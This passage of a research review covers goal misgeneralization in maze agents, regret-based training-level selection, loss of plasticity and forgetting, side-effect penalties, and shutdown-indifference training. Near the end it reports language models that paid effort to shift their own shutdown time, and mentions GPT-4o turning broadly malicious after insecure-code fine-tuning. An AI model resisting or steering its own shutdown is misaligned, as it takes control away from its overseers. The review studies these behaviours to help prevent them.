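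The experiment began with 12 agents, each trained from random weights on a different goal for 3 million steps. Each agent was then copied eight times, and each copy was trained for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This gave 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

In training, an agent encountered only its current goal. In the test, it encountered two objects at once, drawn from a set of 24 that included a new color (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). Each agent played 100 mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Nothing in training rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects, so they might not have done so.

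They were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, separately for each agent, and assumed that the agent picks object A over object B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

The scores work like the ratings that rank chess players, with objects in place of players. This system rules out many patterns of choice. For example, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time has to pick A over C about 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. Across nearly 300 agents, including some from a later experiment, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of pairs, leaving out near-ties. So 24 scores, one per object, summarize most of an agent's choices across 276 pairs. But the scores are fitted to the agent's own choices, so they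 don't yet show that anyone could have predicted those choices from its training.

### Early goals persist and block later ones

Brown and Young compared the scores with the training histories and found that, after a single stage of training, some features influenced an agent's choices much more than others. This happened even though each goal's color and shape predicted the reward equally well. The cross was the most influential, or *salient*, feature, and black was the least. Black is also the color of the maze walls, so agents trained on black objects mostly chose by shape.

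Agents often kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, learned to seek crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature had been rewarded for 3 million steps. On average, the two-stage agents showed the same pattern, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

When the goals did share a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross. This fits the learning rule, which strengthens an action only when the result is better than expected. An agent that already goes to red things reaches the red cross from the start of the second stage, so there is little left to correct.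 For some pairs of goals, the reward did not even drop when the second stage began.

Psychologists have studied this effect in animals and call it *blocking*. A rat that has learned that a light signals food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young based their explanation partly on the best-known theory of such experiments, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972.

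### Predicting the goal from the training history

The model, which Brown and Young call *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, written w. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape, and these depend on w. In symbols, an object with the feature list φ (a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for every other) has the value

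V = φ · Sw,

where S is a table of saliencies that determines how quickly each feature gains value. An agent alone in a maze with the object reaches it with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−V)).

Training then raises the quantity

p + τh(p),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The first term pushes the agent toward the goal. The second keeps it from becoming perfectly reliable, and the number τ sets how strongly. The slope of the whole expression with respect to V is

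(1 − τV) · p(1 − p),

which is zero when V = 1/τ. So training increases the goal's value until it reaches the target 1/τ and then stops. If w₀ stands for the hidden numbers before a stage of training, they end up close to

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ.

The top of the fraction is the shortfall, the amount by which the goal's value is below the target. The rest of the formula divides the shortfall among the hidden numbers. All the settings of w that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and training moves w to the nearest point on it, which is called a *projection*. This is the smallest change that makes the new goal valuable enough, so the agent still values much of what it valued before.

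When features have separate saliencies and don't affect each other, each feature of the goal receives a share of the shortfall proportional to the square of its saliency. Suppose red has saliency 1, cross and ring have saliency 2, the target value is 5 and all values start at zero. If the agent trains on a red cross, the shortfall is 5. Red gets one-fifth of it and cross gets four-fifths, so their values become 1 and 4.

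The agent then trains on a red ring. Red is already worth 1, so the shortfall is only 4. Red gains 0.8 and ring gains 3.2.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of a red cross | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 |

The example reproduces the effects in the experiments. The cross keeps its value of 4, red gets stronger, and the ring ends up with less than the 4 it would have had without the earlier training. In a maze with both objects, the model predicts that the agent goes to the red cross about 69% of the time, even though it trained on the red ring last. This preference would not show during the second stage, because its mazes contain no crosses.

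If the second goal had been a blue ring, it would have shared no feature with the red cross, and the shortfall would have been the full 5. The ring would have reached 4, and training in the opposite order would have given the same final values. Brown and Young also found in the experiments that the order of the stages made a large difference when the goals shared a feature, and they saw no strong effect when the goals shared none.

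The model was fitted to 298 agents, including 190 whose mazes could also contain a distractor, an object that earned nothing. It has only 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all agents. Most describe how training on one feature changes the value of others. For example, training on a cross lowers the value of rings, and training on a diamond raises the value of circles.

The model used only an agent's training history, and it correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young ignored the mazes in which the agent reached neither object, so part of the model's success comes from predicting when an agent will fail to reach anything. A version that used only the last stage of training got 77.3% by the first measure, so earlier training clearly matters.

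The order of training matters much less for prediction. A version of the model that ignored the order, treating all the goals as if the agent had trained on them together, got 87.1%. Ignoring the order may have made little difference partly because half of the 96 two-stage agents had goals with nothing in common, for which the order should hardly matter. When Brown and Young fitted both versions only to one-stage agents and used them to predict the two-stage agents, the version that ignored the order had 9% more error than the order-aware one, compared with about 1% more on the full data. They conclude that order has a real effect but explains only a small part of the differences in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture this effect.

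Each training history was also run with only one seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar histories serve partly as repeats, but without several agents per history, it's unclear how many of the model's errors are due to chance. They tested one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Their model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. This suits objects defined by a list of colors and shapes, but it may not suit goals such as winning a game or following an instruction.

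### Does color beat shape?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents seemed to go by color, while Brown and Young report that shape generally had more influence than color. Brown and Young think this reflects the design of their network, since earlier studies found that convolutional networks trained to recognize images tend to classify by shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had convolutional networks too, so this design doesn't guarantee a preference for shape.

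Part of the disagreement comes from comparing color with shape as a whole, when individual colors and shapes differ in strength. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and plus about 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Shapes are stronger on average, but red and blue are both stronger than the diamond. By these numbers, the cross gets about two-thirds of the value gained in training on a red cross, while the diamond gets about 44% of the value gained on a red diamond. In line with this, the agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, and the one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things.

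Much of the apparent color preference in the thousand-agent study came from agents that relied on a grid in which one of the two objects was invisible. If the researchers are right that agents using the green grid chose the green line over the yellow gem, shape must have mattered to those agents, because both objects are equally bright in that grid.

Agents don't consistently learn colors before shapes or shapes before colors. Which they learn first depends on the particular color and shape, how the picture encodes them, and the network. A designer can measure this for a given system, as Brown and Young did, but the result may not hold for another one.

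### Can the choice of training levels fix the goal?

A designer who predicts that an agent will learn the wrong goal still has to teach it the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares ways of choosing the training levels. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still lose reward. For example, if the proxy goal is to reach the corner where the cheese usually is, a maze is distinguishing only when the cheese is somewhere else.

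Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the return in every level is between 0 and 1 and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always goes to the corner does as well as possible on 99% of the levels and loses at most 1 point on each of the others, so its average is at most 0.01 below the best. Real training never finds exactly the best policy. If it stops within 0.01 of the best, the corner-seeking agent is an acceptable result, even though it may fail almost everywhere once the cheese moves. The researchers' first theorem generalizes this example: if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the training's margin of error, then some policy is nearly optimal in training while pursuing the proxy everywhere. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, since its likelihood depends on which goal the network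 learns more easily.

The alternative is to make the agent's worst case as good as possible. The *regret* of a policy π in a level is the return it gives up there compared with the best policy for that level:

regret(π, level) = max V(π′, level) − V(π, level),

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. The *minimax regret* objective imagines an opponent who always picks the levels with the highest regret, and it selects the policy that does best against this opponent. If the agent ignores the cheese, the opponent moves the cheese away from the corner, and the agent keeps losing until it learns to follow the cheese.

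The second theorem guarantees that this works. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of this minimum therefore has an average regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of levels, including mixes that never occurred in training. The researchers also prove the converse, that any policy this close to the best on every mix is within 0.01 of the minimax regret solution.

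Choosing levels by regret works better here than choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest. In a maze with the cheese walled off, every agent scores zero, so an opponent looking for low scores would keep choosing that maze even though the agent can't learn anything from it. The maze's regret is also zero, so an opponent looking for high regret has no reason to choose it.

The guarantee holds only if the possible training levels include ones that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and the reward is correct in those levels. It is weaker if the agent sees only part of the level. But nobody needs to know the proxy in advance, because the search for high regret should find the levels that expose it.

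The researchers tested the idea in three simple grid games with images 15 squares wide. In the first, the proxy for reaching the cheese was going to the corner, and in the second it was going to a dish that usually had the cheese on it. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests, in which agents hoard keys. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Domain randomization over this mix produced agents with the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless the share was about 10%. In the dish game, about 1% was enough, and training for much longer lowered the requirement only slightly. The 2% that corrected the CoinRun agents falls between these thresholds, so a share that is enough in one game may be far too small in another.

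The regret-based methods keep a store of levels and train more often on those with high estimated regret. One of them, ACCEL, also creates new levels by making small random changes to stored ones. In the corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and with some methods a smaller share was enough. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return in each level, worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

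Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve every level, which is feasible in a small grid but not in most real tasks. A practical substitute for the best possible return is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. If the agent has never reached the cheese in a particular maze, its highest return there is zero, so the estimated regret is also zero and the method drops a maze the agent needs. This problem was worst in the key game, where the distinguishing levels have few chests and an agent seldom earns a high return by chance. ACCEL with this substitute did worse there than ordinary randomization.

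The methods also had trouble finding distinguishing levels that were missing from the original mix. In the main experiments, ACCEL's random changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, and agents that started with no distinguishing levels learned the proxy. When the researchers allowed changes that could create distinguishing levels, such as moving the cheese, ACCEL could prevent this even when the original mix had none. The method still depends on the designer letting the right things vary. If no distinguishing level is available before the agent goes into use, the researchers suggest other approaches, such as an agent that recognizes unfamiliar situations and asks an expert.

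### Feedback from a language model

Sometimes a designer can place the agent in varied levels but has no reward for them. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo in place of a reward. They trained maze agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in the top-right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 10. After two-thirds of the 75 million training steps, they paused training and gave GPT-4 a description of the task and examples of the agent's routes. In 80% of queries, its responses included the possibility that the agent had confused the cheese with its location.

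Following GPT-4's suggestion, the researchers recorded 158 attempts by the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere. GPT-4 then picked the attempt it preferred in each of 1,800 pairs. A network trained on these preferences supplied the reward for the rest of the agent's training, as in the backflip experiment with human judges. This training used only the original mazes, so the agent never trained on mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

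The resulting agents scored higher on mazes with the cheese anywhere for seven of the region sizes and about the same for the others. GPT-4 found the way in only 10% of mazes, all of them solvable in three moves or fewer, but it correctly judged whether a given route reached the cheese 77% of the time. A model that does a task poorly may therefore still be useful for judging it, though guessing would have been right half the time, and the prompt had already told GPT-4 that the aim was to reach the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory describe training only one agent with each method, so some of the differences could be due to the random seed.

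The feedback did not help when the region had size 1, because the cheese was then always in the same corner of the training mazes and both goals led to the same routes.

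## Can an agent be reshaped after its first training?

Post-training starts from a network that can already do a lot. For an agent trained from scratch, the nearest equivalent is a second stage of training, on a new task or in a changed environment. This can go wrong in two ways. In *loss of plasticity*, the network has become bad at learning, so it learns the new task slowly or not at all. Researchers detect this by training a fresh network on the same task and comparing the two. In *catastrophic forgetting*, the agent learns the new task but loses skills it had before, which researchers detect by retesting it on the old task.

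### When early experience spoils later learning

An agent can overfit its first experiences so badly that it fails to recover even after much more training. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) named this effect the *primacy bias* in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an algorithm that stores experience in a *replay buffer* and learns from it repeatedly. In one experiment, the agent collected 100 steps of experience, updated its network 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then trained normally. It still had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

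No practical project would train this way, but a milder version, in which an agent made nine updates per step instead of the usual one, also led to poor performance. The agent's data were not the cause, because a fresh network trained on its stored experience learned quickly and came close to the best possible score.

Their remedy is to periodically *reset* part of the agent, replacing the weights of its last few layers with new random ones while keeping the replay buffer. They tried this on three algorithms. Each score below is the average of the middle half of the results, so that extreme runs count for less.

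| Tasks | What they reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, about two hours of play (human level = 1) | Last of five layers | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Simulated robots that receive positions and speeds (maximum 1,000) | Whole network | 501 | 656 |
| Simulated robots that receive images (maximum 1,000) | Last three of seven layers | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when the agent reused its data heavily. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled the score on robot tasks where the agent receives positions and speeds. On a running task that the agent already learned reliably, they only caused brief dips in performance. Emptying the buffer of stored experience as well was very harmful, because the agent uses it to relearn its behavior after a reset, often within a few thousand steps. Resets therefore help an agent learn a task better, but they don't carry a finished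 behavior over into new training.

The primacy bias also differs from the lasting early preferences that Brown and Young found in their maze agents, which still learned each new goal.

### Why networks stop learning

Loss of plasticity can also build up slowly. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk with Proximal Policy Optimization and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The ant did well until the first change, then got worse and worse. They then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing in every episode. An agent's own behavior keeps changing the data it learns from, even when the environment stays the same.

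The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues also trained networks to tell apart two kinds of image, then another two, and so on. The networks got up to 88% right on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair they did about as well as a single-layer network, or worse.

Inside the failing networks, the researchers found three changes:

- Many units had become *dormant*, meaning that they were almost never active. A typical unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. If that happens for every picture, the unit receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it.
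- The weights had grown. *SingularClip* (2026) explains why this can matter in networks whose output stays the same when all the weights are multiplied by a number c. The gradient is then 1/c times as large, so if the weights triple, each update has a third of its former size.
- The remaining units had become more alike, which left the network with fewer distinct features to build on.

Researchers disagree about which of these changes causes the loss of plasticity. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) cites evidence that the size of the weights at the end of training doesn't consistently predict plasticity, partly because units that have stopped passing on gradients also stop adding to weight growth. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that remedies such as reviving dormant units don't explain why plasticity disappears.

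Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, *continual backpropagation*, works without a settled answer. It gives each unit a usefulness score u, which it updates at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|,

where h is the unit's output and w are the weights that carry this output to the next layer. Every so often, the algorithm replaces the unit with the lowest score. It gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's behavior doesn't change at that moment. A new unit would immediately have the lowest score, so the algorithm protects it for a fixed number of updates. In one of the image experiments, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

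With this method and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. The penalty alone reduced the decline, but it kept the weights so small that the ant did not settle on a good way of walking.

Other studies found loss of plasticity in more settings and showed that remedies don't always transfer. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cycled agents through a series of Atari games and found that the agents lost the ability to learn good policies. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents that learn only from their current policy's actions. Several established remedies failed, and some did worse than no remedy, but a group of "regenerative" methods worked consistently, including in Procgen. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in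 *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks. Noise could speed up the loss of plasticity in harder tasks and slow it in easier ones. In the hardest settings, instability in how the agent estimates its returns caused most of the harm to performance.

Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur when there are few tasks. Post-training adds one or a few stages, so an agent given a single new task may keep its plasticity, as Brown and Young's agents seem to have done. Forgetting, however, can happen in the first of these stages.

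### Skills that vanish before they are needed

Suppose a robot arm can pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, and engineers now want it to open a drawer first and then move the object inside. Early in the new training, the arm can't yet open the drawer, so it never reaches the object. Every update changes weights that the old skill also uses, and without practice at moving the object, nothing corrects the damage. By the time the arm learns to open the drawer, it can no longer move the object.

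In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern in two video games and a simulated robot task. They compared plain further training with methods that protect old skills.

| Environment | What the agent could do beforehand | Plain further training | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Score about 5,000 points | Score fell and did not recover | Kickstarting: over 10,000 points |
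| Montezuma's Revenge | Play from Room 7 onward | Success in Room 7 fell and never fully returned | Rehearsal: success stayed near its original level |
| Robot task with four stages | Complete the last two stages | About the same as training from scratch | Rehearsal: all four stages in 80% of attempts |

Completing four stages in a row 80% of the time requires about 95% success at each. Without protection against forgetting, the robot's first training gave it almost no benefit. After 100,000 steps, its success at the last stage had dropped to zero, although the network still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. After 500,000 steps, those probabilities had collapsed too. When the robot eventually relearned the stage, it used a different policy.

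Kickstarting and rehearsal both add a penalty when the new policy departs from the old one. In a given situation s, the penalty is

Σ π_old(a | s) · log [π_old(a | s) / π_new(a | s)],

summed over the actions a. It is zero when the two policies agree. Rehearsal applies it to recorded situations from the first training, and kickstarting applies it to the situations that the agent meets now. Kickstarting failed in the robot task and Montezuma's Revenge, because the old policy had never trained on the early stages and gave bad guidance there. In NetHack, the old policy was reasonable from the start, so copying it was enough.

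Even in NetHack, kickstarting did not preserve the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle, while rehearsal did. The puzzle is in a side branch of the dungeon, and solving it earns nothing immediately but unlocks valuable equipment. The agent seldom got that far early in the new training, so kickstarting rarely covered the puzzle and the skill faded.

A third method, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old skill. It usually worked better than plain further training, but never as well as the best alternative. All three methods can also preserve too much of the old behavior, since an agent that stays close to a poor policy can't improve on it.

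The NetHack agent first learned by imitating 115 billion steps of play by a hand-written program, so it was not strictly trained from scratch. The other two agents lost their skills in the same way.

### What a world model keeps

An agent such as DreamerV3 learns a world model and trains a policy inside it, and it can forget either one. Nijjer (2026) tested the two separately in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*. The agent learned four small grid games one after another. It kept all its past experience in the replay buffer, and the world model continued to learn from it.

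The agent's score on the second game still fell from a competent level to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs, where 0.6 counted as a pass. Only the policy had decayed; the world model distinguished successful moments in that game from unsuccessful ones as well as it had when the game was new.

Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill using imagined play alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, and in one of them the agent also lost most of its ability at another game. Nijjer also had the agent imagine many attempts and imitate the quarter that the world model scored highest. This restored the skill in all three runs within 7,500 updates, without any new steps in the game. Using this method throughout training let the agent retain all four games in every run, and all eight in a longer series. Agents that imitated stored successes from real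 play also passed every four-game test, but scored somewhat lower on the hardest game.

The result comes from three runs of a 17-million-weight agent in tiny games, so it needs repeating at a larger scale. It also depends on the buffer of stored experience. Without the buffer, the world model was overwritten along with the policy.

Remembering old situations is different from being useful in new ones. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained two kinds of agent with world models in one room of a four-room grid for 100,000 steps. They then measured how well the models predicted the result of each move in the other rooms, with no further training. The rules were identical everywhere: "forward" moves the agent one square unless something blocks it. The measure was

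G = log₁₀(error in the new situation / average error in the training room),

so a value of 1 means ten times the error.

When the agent received its coordinates and direction, prediction errors rose in the other rooms, especially where both coordinates lay outside the training range. They also rose when the researchers moved the original room, unchanged, 26 or 39 squares along the grid. When the agent instead received its distances from the nearest obstacles, predictions stayed much more accurate. For agents that received both kinds of information, accuracy was in between.

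The experiment changed the coordinates but not the distances, so its design explains some of this contrast. But real cameras and sensors also mix information that stays the same with information that changes, and the networks did not learn to separate the two. Mesbah and Wu call their study preliminary. It measured predictions one step ahead, not rewards, and it did not continue training in the new rooms. It still shows an obstacle to continual training, because a model that can't apply a rule it has learned in a new place has to relearn it there. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) proposes a larger test, in which robots have to combine skills they learned earlier.

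### Does pretraining make the difference?

Some robot controllers, such as RT-2, start from large pretrained networks. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained such controllers by reinforcement learning on one task after another, with no protection against forgetting. Average success on one set of tasks rose from 57% to 81%, and success on earlier tasks hardly fell as the robot learned later ones. Success on tasks left out of this training also rose, from about 52% to 57%.

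The method left the original weights W₀ frozen and trained only a small correction, W = W₀ + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. For a 7-billion-weight model, this meant about 100 million adjustable numbers. Three changes to the recipe each ruined the result:

- When the researchers trained all the weights directly, success fell to 7%.
- When they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation of demonstrations, it fell to 30%.
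- When they used a network of 12 million weights that began at about 67%, it fell to 13%.

Hu and colleagues attribute the small network's failure partly to geometry. In a network with many weights, two random directions of change are almost perpendicular, so learning one thing seldom disturbs another. But the typical overlap is about 1/√d for d weights, which is only 0.0003 even for the small network, so random directions can't explain its forgetting. Better evidence comes from a direct measurement, in which the new task's updates disturbed old knowledge about eight times as much in the small network as in the large one. However, the two networks differed in size, design and breadth of pretraining, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of pretraining.

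*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compares versions of one network design that started from either random or pretrained weights. All versions learned ten tasks in sequence by imitating demonstrations. When they could rehearse about 20% of the old data, none forgot much, but the pretrained versions succeeded 86% to 90% of the time and the version trained from scratch 66%. The pretrained versions' advantage in retention grew as the amount of rehearsal data shrank. Without rehearsal, even the pretrained versions lost about 70 percentage points on earlier tasks, though a few steps of further training restored the skills.

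The evidence on language models is also mixed. In *RL's Razor* (2025), supervised fine-tuning improved a new skill but substantially weakened old ones, while reinforcement learning preserved more of them. The further a model's outputs had moved from the original's, the more it had forgotten. One explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens only actions that the model already takes sometimes, while a demonstration can strengthen an action that the model almost never takes. But *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can retain old abilities about as well as a method that learns from the model's own outputs, if developers choose its settings with retention in mind. Reinforcement learning can also lead to forgetting, as it did in Wołczyk and colleagues' game agents, which were learning from their own play.

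GPT-4o picked up broad misbehavior from 6,000 examples and lost it after 120 more, while the ant had 2 million steps to adapt to each new floor. These counts aren't directly comparable, because an example is a whole written reply and a step is one movement. Nijjer's agent shows that a small agent can recover a lost skill with no new experience if some part of it still holds the relevant knowledge.

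Language models generally keep most of their abilities through post-training, whereas agents trained from scratch often lose whatever they don't rehearse. In both, further training also affects behavior it doesn't target. Training on insecure code gave GPT-4o a recognizable pattern of malice in unrelated conversations. In the agents, the side effects were mostly damage to existing skills, such as the loss of skill at one game during a failed attempt to restore skill at another.

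None of these experiments compares agents with and without pretraining under matched conditions. A matched comparison would use one network design, give the pretrained and untrained versions the same narrow reward, and test how both behave on unrelated tasks. The comparison of pretrained and untrained robot controllers used matched networks, but it trained them on demonstrations instead of rewards and measured only how often the robots completed their tasks.

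## Do trained habits such as caution and cooperation carry over?

Much of what people call character is a way of acting rather than a goal. Two drivers can have the same destination, but only one may let others merge. Researchers have tried to teach a few such habits to agents trained from scratch, including not disturbing their surroundings, being indifferent to shutdown and working with others. An agent that has learned a general habit, and not just responses to familiar situations, should keep it in new levels and with new partners.

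### Caution in a world of living cells

A designer can reward a cleaning robot for a clean floor but can't list everything it should avoid breaking on the way. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a set of games built around this problem. They use John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its neighbors determine its next state. The agent moves around the grid and earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns don't affect the reward, but many are fragile, and the agent can disturb one just by walking up to it. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from how they would have been without the agent.

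Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a penalty that doesn't mention green cells. It charges the agent for changing how well it could pursue some other, arbitrary goal. To create that goal, the agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers recorded what it saw. A network then learned to compress each image into a single number, which served as an *auxiliary reward*. The number has no particular meaning to a person. Over the next million steps, another network learned Q(s, a), the total auxiliary reward the agent could expect after taking action a in situation s. Finally, a new agent trained for 3.9 million steps on the reward

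R(s, a) − λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|,

where R is the ordinary reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is small for anything the agent can easily undo. Suppose the auxiliary reward is between 0 and 1 per step. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.97, its discounted total can't exceed about 33. If the agent can get from either of two situations to the other in one step, their values differ by at most 1, and if it needs five steps, by at most 4.7. The penalty for pushing a crate is therefore small, while the penalty for permanently destroying a pattern can be much larger. The penalty depends only on the size of the change, so the agent is also penalized for becoming much better at the auxiliary goal.

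Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to the unpenalized agent | Reward, relative to the unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

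They also tried a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the three tasks without random new cells, it limited side effects about as well or better, though the agent usually earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, where the grid changes regardless of what the agent does, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

These scores come from the eight levels each agent had trained on. On the easiest task, Turner and colleagues also raised the number of levels to 16, 32 and finally an unlimited supply, where every episode took place in a new level. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, but at each number, even the worst version of the penalty led to fewer side effects than training without it. With unlimited levels, a version that compressed each image into 16 numbers instead of one could cut side effects substantially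 without losing reward. When the penalty strength λ was five times its usual value, the agent became more timid, and at higher values it stopped moving altogether.

Some caution carries over to new levels of the same kind. The results are better evidence that the training method is useful than that the agents are cautious, because the researchers trained agents separately for each task with the penalty in force. They didn't remove the penalty and give a trained agent a different task. The score also counts only damage to green cells, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would be careful with anything else.

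### Indifference to being switched off

An agent that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about when they are switched off, while still preferring to do well in whatever time they have. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in small grids. In the main example, the agent has four steps to collect coins before the run ends, and pressing a button gives it four more. It can reach a coin worth 3 points with the extra time, but at best a coin worth 2 without it. An agent trained with an ordinary reward learns to press the button almost every time.

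Thornley and colleagues instead have the agent play the same grid many times in a row and make repeating a choice less profitable. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where a is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate between the two. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can.

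Over a series of 32 runs with two possible lengths, an agent that always gets the best coin earns a reward of about 15.9 if it always presses the button and about 32.7 if it presses it half the time.

The researchers measure *neutrality* as the unpredictability of the run's length, in bits, so with two possible lengths, the maximum is 1. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The 2024 agents stored their policies in tables, and the researchers tested them in the grid where they had trained. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotation, reflection or shifted copy of a training grid. They used the learning algorithms Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C).

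| Agent and reward | Test | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, ordinary reward | Same grid as training | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Table, new reward | Same grid as training | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PPO network, ordinary reward | Unseen grids | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO network, new reward | Unseen grids | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C network, ordinary reward | Unseen grids | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C network, new reward | Unseen grids | 0.77 | 0.74 |

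An agent would score a neutrality of 0.75 if it chose one length about 79% of the time in every grid. The habit of varying the length therefore carried over to unseen grids, though imperfectly. The agents trained with the new reward also collected a larger share of the coins in the unseen grids, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices reduced overfitting, as they did in CoinRun.

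An agent that chooses at random how long to run might still give something up to avoid shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent trained to choose this way wouldn't, because doing so would be like freely deciding to flip a coin and then paying to bias it. Testing this requires situations where the agent can give something up for a better chance of a later shutdown. They planned such tests for gridworld agents, but the evidence so far comes from language models.

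The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* describes these tests on four models fine-tuned on choices between shutdown times. In one example, a model writes a legal brief and has a 35% chance of being shut down at the later of two times. It can raise this chance to 75% by spending effort on a script that manages its own running time, but the brief would be two points worse at either shutdown time. The expected score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5, because later briefs score higher. Qwen3-14B accepted such trade-offs 87% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 68% after training with the new reward. Across the four models, the new reward lowered the rate by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 percentage points when the expected gain was small.

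Added randomness doesn't fully explain the change, because Qwen3-14B's rate on the small-gain test fell to 45%, and random noise would only have moved it toward 50%. But on the main test, all four models still paid to influence shutdown in at least about two-thirds of cases. The researchers had rerun their language-model experiments after finding that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results.

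The gridworld agents learned to vary the length of a run in grids built from familiar parts, but it is still unknown whether they would refuse to give anything up for a longer run. Thornley and colleagues argue that indifference to run length may be easier to reward correctly than a complicated human goal, and may generalize better, because it is a simple rule and developers can easily observe when a run ends. They have not yet compared the two.

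### Cooperating with strangers

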